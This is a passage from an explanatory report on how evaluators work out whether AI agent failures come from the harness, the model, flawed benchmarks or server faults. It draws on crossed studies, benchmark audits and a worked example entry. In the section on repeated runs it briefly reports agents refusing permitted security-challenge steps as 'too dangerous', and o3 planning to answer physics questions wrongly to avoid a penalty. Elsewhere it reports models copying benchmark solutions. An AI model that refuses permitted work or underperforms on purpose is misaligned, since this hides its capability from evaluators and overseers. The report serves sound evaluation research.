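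In this invented example, a weak and a strong model each run in a plain harness and in a rich one with better tools and memory:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Strong model | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 37.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

The weak model's effect is −10 points and the plain harness's effect is −12.5, so the predicted score for the two together is 50 − 10 − 12.5 = 27.5%. The actual score is 20%, so the interaction is −7.5 points. The rich harness adds 40 points to the weak model and 10 to the strong one, whereas with no interaction it would add 25 to each.

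The weak model failed 80% of its tasks in the plain harness. Switching to the rich harness cuts that failure rate by 40 percentage points, switching to the strong model cuts it by 35, and doing both cuts it by 45. The share of the improvement credited to each change depends on which comes first. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 40 points and the model for 5, but if the model changes first, it accounts for 35 and the harness for 10. Both orders use the same four scores, so blaming only the harness or only the model is arbitrary.

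The Shapley value would give 25 points to the harness and 20 to the model, but this split doesn't show that either change alone achieves most of what both achieve together. It is more useful to say that the two repairs largely substitute for each other. If neither change breaks a task that worked before, at least 30 of every 100 tasks (40 + 35 − 45) could be fixed by either change alone. Another 35 fail even after both changes, so they need a different explanation.

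Astra's results have a similar pattern, with reasoning effort in place of model strength. Compared with low effort in the Standard harness, raising the effort to the maximum adds 45.2 points and switching to the Provider Adapter adds 80.5. Doing both adds 81.1, only 0.6 more than the switch alone, partly because scores can't go above 100%.

A crossed design also needs repeated runs. With only one run for each pair, the interaction includes whatever luck that run happened to have.

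### What crossed studies have found

Harness-Bench, by Yao and colleagues, is the largest of these studies. The revised version has 300 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating records, and 20,454 runs, up from 106 tasks and 5,194 runs in the first version. Each of the ten models ran each of the 274 general tasks once in each of the seven harnesses. No harness was best for every model. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points.

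The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model that scored 65.1% in the OpenCode harness and 25.9% in Goose. In the published results, the model averages 52.8% across harnesses, Goose averages 62.5% across models, and the overall mean is 65.0%. If the effects of model and harness simply added together, the model would score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3% in Goose. Its actual score was 24.4 points lower, and this difference is the interaction between model and harness.

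Part of the gap comes from Qwen calling tools that Goose doesn't have. In the logs of 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 such calls, 68 of them for a tool to read files. OpenCode has such a tool. In Goose, the model has to read text files through the command line, which other models managed to do. An engineer could blame Goose for lacking the tool or Qwen for not adapting to the tools it has, and fixing either would help. These calls don't explain the whole gap, because they occurred in only 33 of the 261 tasks. In one task, Qwen eventually accessed the files in Goose, but then wrote no plan and left six of the required files missing.

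One model that does badly with a harness can also distort the harness's average. Goose is 2.5 points below the overall mean with Qwen included, but 0.2 points above without it. A harness effect therefore applies to a particular set of models, and someone who uses a different model may see a very different effect.

The harness may also change how a model fails more than how often. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 programming tasks. Pass rates within a model differed by at most 8 points, which is close to what chance could produce with so few tasks. The kinds of failure differed more. Each cell gives the number of failures for Qwen 3.6 Plus and then for MiniMax M2.5:

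| Harness | Reasoning | Verification | Out of time | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 20, 15 | 0, 0 | 3, 7 | 1, 8 |
| OpenCode | 15, 16 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 3, 1 | 6, 8 | 5, 6 | 6, 6 |

Vats and Golev conclude that each harness has its own failure pattern regardless of the model. They report that Goose stops when it is stuck, while OpenHands-SDK keeps going until it accepts a plausible wrong solution or runs out of turns. This contrast appears with both models. The evidence for a distinct OpenCode pattern is weaker, since reasoning failures are the largest group there too. OpenCode also had no turn limit, so it could not fail by running out of turns. In four of the six model-harness pairs, the failure table lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the published pass rate implies.

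Even so, the result is a reason for caution when inferring a failure's cause from its category. If a task is too hard for Qwen, the failure might be classed as a reasoning failure in Goose and as a failure to verify in OpenHands-SDK. An engineer who responded by adding a better check to OpenHands-SDK might only turn wrong solutions into runs that end with no solution.

Score differences between harnesses are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of a programming benchmark, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, and repeating a run in the same harness also changed 13%. A task that fails in one harness and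 passes in another is therefore weak evidence against the first harness until someone reruns the task there.

On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent shrank to 0.2 points across four models. Differences between models were much larger. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 depending on the harness, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15. The model's capability explains most of those failures far better than the harness does.

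Liu and Han did find large effects in particular pairs of model and harness, and in opposite directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. They connect the first result to OpenCode not continuing long answers that hit an output limit. An engineer could test this by raising the limit.

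These harnesses are all finished products that keep a record of the work, and they differ less than the two ARC Prize used. This is probably why the effects are so much smaller than Astra's. The number of tasks also affects what a study can detect. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

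### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Some of Yao and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models depend less on the harness, in which case the problem would shrink as models improve. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), or −0.67 without Qwen. But the pattern was weaker for tasks that a model completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little, but its share of fully completed tasks varied by 9.1 points between harnesses. A stronger model may therefore do most of a task in any harness but still need a good one to finish it.

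Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea directly. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published his predictions before collecting data, including that the leading models would be less sensitive to the harness. He planned 6,255 runs, covering five models, three harnesses and three attempts at each of 139 questions, and completed 5,907. One harness, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

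A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models spoiled some runs, so Starace analysed the results with and without them. These are the gaps between the best and worst harness for the three Anthropic models, from weakest to strongest, without the spoiled runs:

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
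| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

As Starace had predicted, the gap shrank on the easier questions as the models got stronger, but it didn't shrink on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and we can't rely on better models to close the gap.

The 28 points reflect differences in tools as well as in how the harness organises the work. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The result also depends on whether spoiled runs are left out or counted as failures. If they count as failures, the gaps on the harder questions are 20, 10 and 14 points, and Haiku's is the largest. Leaving them out may favour the harnesses that lost the most runs, if those runs were on harder questions. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the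 gaps might be different in normal use.

The gap also depends on how close the model's score is to 0% or 100%. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to success, a harness that adds one unit of ability would raise a model's score from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98% or from 0.7% to 1.9%. Harness effects can therefore seem to disappear on a test that is too easy or too hard for a model and reappear on another test. This could explain some of the difference between Starace's easier and harder questions, but it explains little of the pattern in Harness-Bench, where even the best model averaged about 71%.

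Together, the studies suggest that stronger models depend less on the harness for tasks they already do well, but may depend on it just as much for tasks near the limit of their ability. Astra was the strongest model yet tested on ARC-AGI-3, and it still gained at least 36 points from a different harness.

### Faults in the servers

A failure can also come from outside both the model and the harness. In Starace's spoiled runs, Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the software on his side couldn't read. The two structured harnesses lost the most runs with Opus 4.7, so counting those runs as failures made the structured harnesses look worse than they were.

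Faults in the serving infrastructure can also make a model seem less capable without producing any error message. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
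- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might suddenly contain Thai characters, or a program an obvious syntax error.
- **A compiler bug.** To choose the next token, the servers used a fast approximate method for finding the most probable ones. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on what the server had run before and whether debugging tools were on.

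In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler bug. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, and the hidden bug began causing problems. As with the image captioner, a correct repair to one part exposed a fault in another.

Anthropic says its own tests missed the decline because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging across all requests also obscured the problem. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.16 points. Misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points, which is still within the variation found in research cited by Liu and Han, where ten identical runs of a programming benchmark differed by up to 6 points. But the routing was "sticky",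 so someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. That person would have experienced nearly the full 20-point drop, while others noticed nothing.

The 2025 bugs affected Anthropic's own programming interface, so testing the model there could not have ruled it out as the cause. The interface was a good control for the Claude Code complaints of 2026 only because those faults were in the product built on top of it. A better control in 2025 was the same model on another company's servers. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, and the corrupted output did not occur. An evaluator who ran the same questions on both services, many times and at the same hour, could have seen that the model could still answer them.

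## How an evaluation report should decide and state the cause

No single test separates a faulty part from a lack of capability, so an evaluator has to combine several, and the order matters. A repair test means little if the answer key is wrong, and an estimate of the model's ability means little if a broken retriever lowered it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend dealing with problems in the test environment first, because they can distort a measurement of capability. These five questions follow the same principle:

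1. Is the test sound?
2. Does the failure recur over repeated runs?
3. Does it survive a change of harness?
4. Does repairing one component restore success on fresh tasks?
5. Is the failure expected at the model's general level?

The evaluator should first write down what the result is meant to show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tight token limit. The limit makes the score misleading if the test is meant to measure how well an agent can carry out cyberattacks in general. If the test is meant to measure one particular combination of model, harness and budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to other budgets.

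### Checking the test

An audit by OpenAI shows how often the test itself can be at fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, whose solutions must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

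In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, such as fixes for two other bugs.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited. But the problems o3 often failed are the relevant ones for explaining its failures, and more than half of them had a serious flaw. Only the other 56 are reasonable evidence of a limit on the model, although o3 might also have failed fair versions of the 82.

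OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is therefore a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. It doesn't count any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

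Flawed tests can also raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers thought the main problem was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some models may already know the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

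An evaluator who audits only failures can only raise the score, because answers wrongly marked as passes go unchecked. It is better to audit a random sample of passes as well. A simple test of the grader is to give it a correct answer in an unusual form and a plausible wrong answer, and see whether it grades both correctly.

### Repeating the run and changing the harness

In the experience of METR, success on a task can vary a lot between identical runs, even when the model always picks its most likely token. The number of repeats needed depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. If all n runs fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

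1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a system fails every independent attempt at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 63% after 3 attempts, 26% after 10 and about 5% after 64. Three failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that the system can't do the task.

The formula assumes independent runs, but a server fault can spoil a whole batch. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that outside evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores to detect when a provider is serving a degraded model. The report should also record the provider's name and the dates of the runs, because some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026).

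If a failure recurs, the evaluator should change the harness next, ideally in a crossed design with several models. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another, so testing one alternative harness may not be enough. If the failure disappears, something in the first harness contributed to it, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether that was a prompt, a tool or the memory.

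If the failure persists, the two harnesses may share a fault, or the model may not be trying. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 computer-security challenges, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. The logs showed that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Such refusals could easily recur under a different harness, and they would look like inability if only the score were reported. Searching the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were phrased differently, so there is no good substitute for reading failed runs. A model may also fail deliberately. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

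### Testing a repair on fresh tasks

Evaluators can use logs to find clues about which part to repair. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, then had a language model search 1,634 of the logs for specific kinds of problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

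A barrier may stop one agent and only delay another, so these barriers didn't necessarily cause 40% of the failures. On two of the three benchmarks Kirgis and colleagues searched, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they succeeded. Agents that corrected an error partway through were also 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. To find out whether a barrier caused a failure, an evaluator has to remove it and see what happens. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

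The repair has to work on tasks that weren't used to find it. Kapoor and colleagues found actual benchmark questions in the prompt of an example harness from the official repository for TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and excluded its results. Anyone who had moved a failing model into that harness might have seen the failures disappear and wrongly blamed the previous harness.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb. With 40 tasks, they leave about 10 for the final test, too few to detect anything except a large effect. An evaluator who wants to show that a repair generalises will often have to write new tasks.

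A convincing repair test needs two more comparisons. Evaluators should run some of the fresh tasks without the repair, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. The system should also still pass the tasks it passed before the repair.

### Comparing the failure with the model's general level

The evaluator can use an ability estimate from runs without known faults, together with independent difficulty ratings, to calculate the expected number of failures and compare it with the actual number.

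Better tools for this are becoming available. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in scores, and they demonstrate the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. METR recommends a cruder check, which is whether the success rate approaches 100% as tasks get easier. If a system fails easy tasks but passes much harder ones, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading those logs first.

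An expected failure can still have a fixable cause, so this calculation shouldn't replace the repair test. The calculation is most useful when no repair has worked and the evaluator has to decide whether the cause is a narrow gap in the model or a limit on its overall capability.

### Which answers support which verdict

| Verdict | Test sound? | Recurs? | Survives a new harness? | One repair works on fresh tasks? | Expected at general level? |
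|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | No | – | – | – | – |
| Chance | Yes | Only occasionally | – | – | – |
| Faulty external component | Yes | Yes | Only if the new harness shares the part | Yes | Usually no |
| Interaction failure | Yes | Yes | Depends on the pairing | Only in combination | Usually no |
| Narrow gap in the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limited overall capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

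Results won't always match a single row. For example, a repair may fix a failure that was expected, because either a better tool or a stronger model would be enough. The report should then list both repairs.

Limited overall capability is the hardest cause to establish because the evidence for it consists partly of failed repairs, and someone may later find a repair that works. The report should therefore list the repairs the evaluator tried. Positive evidence also helps, such as a stronger model succeeding in the same harness, or the original model failing equally difficult tasks that use none of the same tools.

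A report should give the cause as "undetermined" if nobody kept the logs needed for a repair test, or if the results are too imprecise. Suppose a system succeeds on 3 of 10 fresh tasks before a repair and on 6 of 10 similar tasks after it. A gain at least this large would occur by chance almost one time in five even if the repair did nothing, so the result doesn't settle whether the repair helped. The cause is also undetermined when two explanations predict the same results and no practical test would separate them. The report should name the remaining explanations and the next test to run, or readers may take "undetermined" to mean that nobody investigated.

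### What each mistake costs

An evaluator who mistakes a fixable fault for a limit on capability will underestimate the model, and one who makes the opposite mistake will overestimate it. METR acknowledges this about its own method.

Understating a model's ability matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score may be the reason for releasing the model. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model could complete 60%, but a bug in the harness ruins half of its successful attempts, so it scores 30%. Under METR's example protocol, evaluators repeat the tasks until they are confident that the score is below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. With this bug, more repeats would only make them more confident in the wrong score. Evaluators following the protocol therefore also consider whether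 another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance.

Small faults can have large effects on strict measures, such as one that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes on 59% of tasks, but if an ambiguous instruction lowers its success rate to 80%, it passes on only 33%. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of TAU-bench caused this measure to underestimate performance by nearly 50%.

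The opposite mistake is to blame a component when the cause is overall capability, which leads to repairs that don't generalise. A team might add hints to the prompt until nine of its ten failed tasks pass, then find that success on 100 fresh tasks has risen only from 40% to 43%. The team has spent its time fixing those particular tasks, and anyone who relied on the first result would greatly overestimate the system.

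The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that the fault is fixable, and suppose that missing a fixable fault costs 20 times as much as looking for a repair that doesn't exist. Acting as if the model has reached its limit is then the cheaper choice only if

p × 20 < (1 − p) × 1

which means that p must be below about 5%. If the two mistakes cost the same, anything below 50% would do. A safety team and a product team can therefore reasonably act differently on the same evidence. This is a good reason for the report to state the probability itself and not only a verdict, since its author may not know what each mistake would cost the reader.

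### What current reporting practice covers

Official guidance covers collecting evidence more fully than explaining failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and read failed runs and sort the failures into categories. But its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for guidance specific to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that does include a section on analysing and reporting results.

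A more specific standard exists for chemical and biological risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria in six categories, which developers can use as a checklist and outsiders can use to judge a published report. It was created because many reports don't contain enough information for outsiders to assess the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with the standard, notes that several companies already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI institutes. That may be enough for the institutes, but other researchers can't check an explanation of a failure without seeing the evidence for it.

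The most useful addition to ordinary reports would be the result for each task and each run. Two systems can both score 70% but fail different tasks. An outsider who sees only the averages can't tell whether the failures are concentrated on easy tasks or on tasks that use one tool. OpenAI could choose its 138 problems only because it had o3's results on each one. Kapoor and colleagues have published the logs of all their runs, and Kirgis and colleagues report that some prominent coding-agent leaderboards have started releasing theirs.

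Publishing everything may let later models learn the tasks and answers from the logs. For a benchmark that has to stay secret, a developer could publish the results under anonymous task numbers and show the logs to a few outside reviewers. Anyone could then look for patterns in the failures, although only the reviewers could check the causes.

### A model entry

The entry below shows how a report might explain the failed leave question and others like it. All the details and figures are invented.

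| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant answers 22 instead of 18 to the part-time leave question. It also usually fails six of nine other questions that combine two handbook rules. |
| Configuration | Model M, version of 1 September, from provider P, at medium reasoning effort. Harness 2.3. The retriever returns five passages from the current handbook. |
| Test | Two members of staff answered all ten questions from the handbook and agreed with the key. The grader accepts "18", "18 days" and "eighteen". |
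| Repeated runs | 31 successes in 100 runs (ten per question, over five days). The leave question failed all ten times. |
| Other harness | 33 successes in 100 runs, with the same retriever. |
| Logs | One of the two required pages was missing in 66 of the 69 failed runs and in 1 of the 31 successful ones. |
| Repair | On 20 fresh questions with five runs each, success was 34% without changes, 33% with an irrelevant page added and 88% with the missing page added. Seventeen questions improved and none got worse. Of 50 unrelated tasks that passed before, 49 still passed. |
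| Expected result | 82% success, based on tests that gave the model all the pages it needed. |
| Verdict | Component attribution. The retriever often misses one of the two pages. The 12% of runs that still fail with both pages are no more than the model's ability would lead one to expect. |
| Confidence | About 90% that the retriever is the main cause of failures on two-rule questions. The reason it misses pages is undetermined. |
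| What would change the verdict | Success stays below 60% on new two-rule questions after engineers fix the retriever, or the model fails just as often when both rules are on one page. Nobody has tried a stronger model, which might notice the gap and search again. If it succeeds with the old retriever, this entry should list both repairs. |
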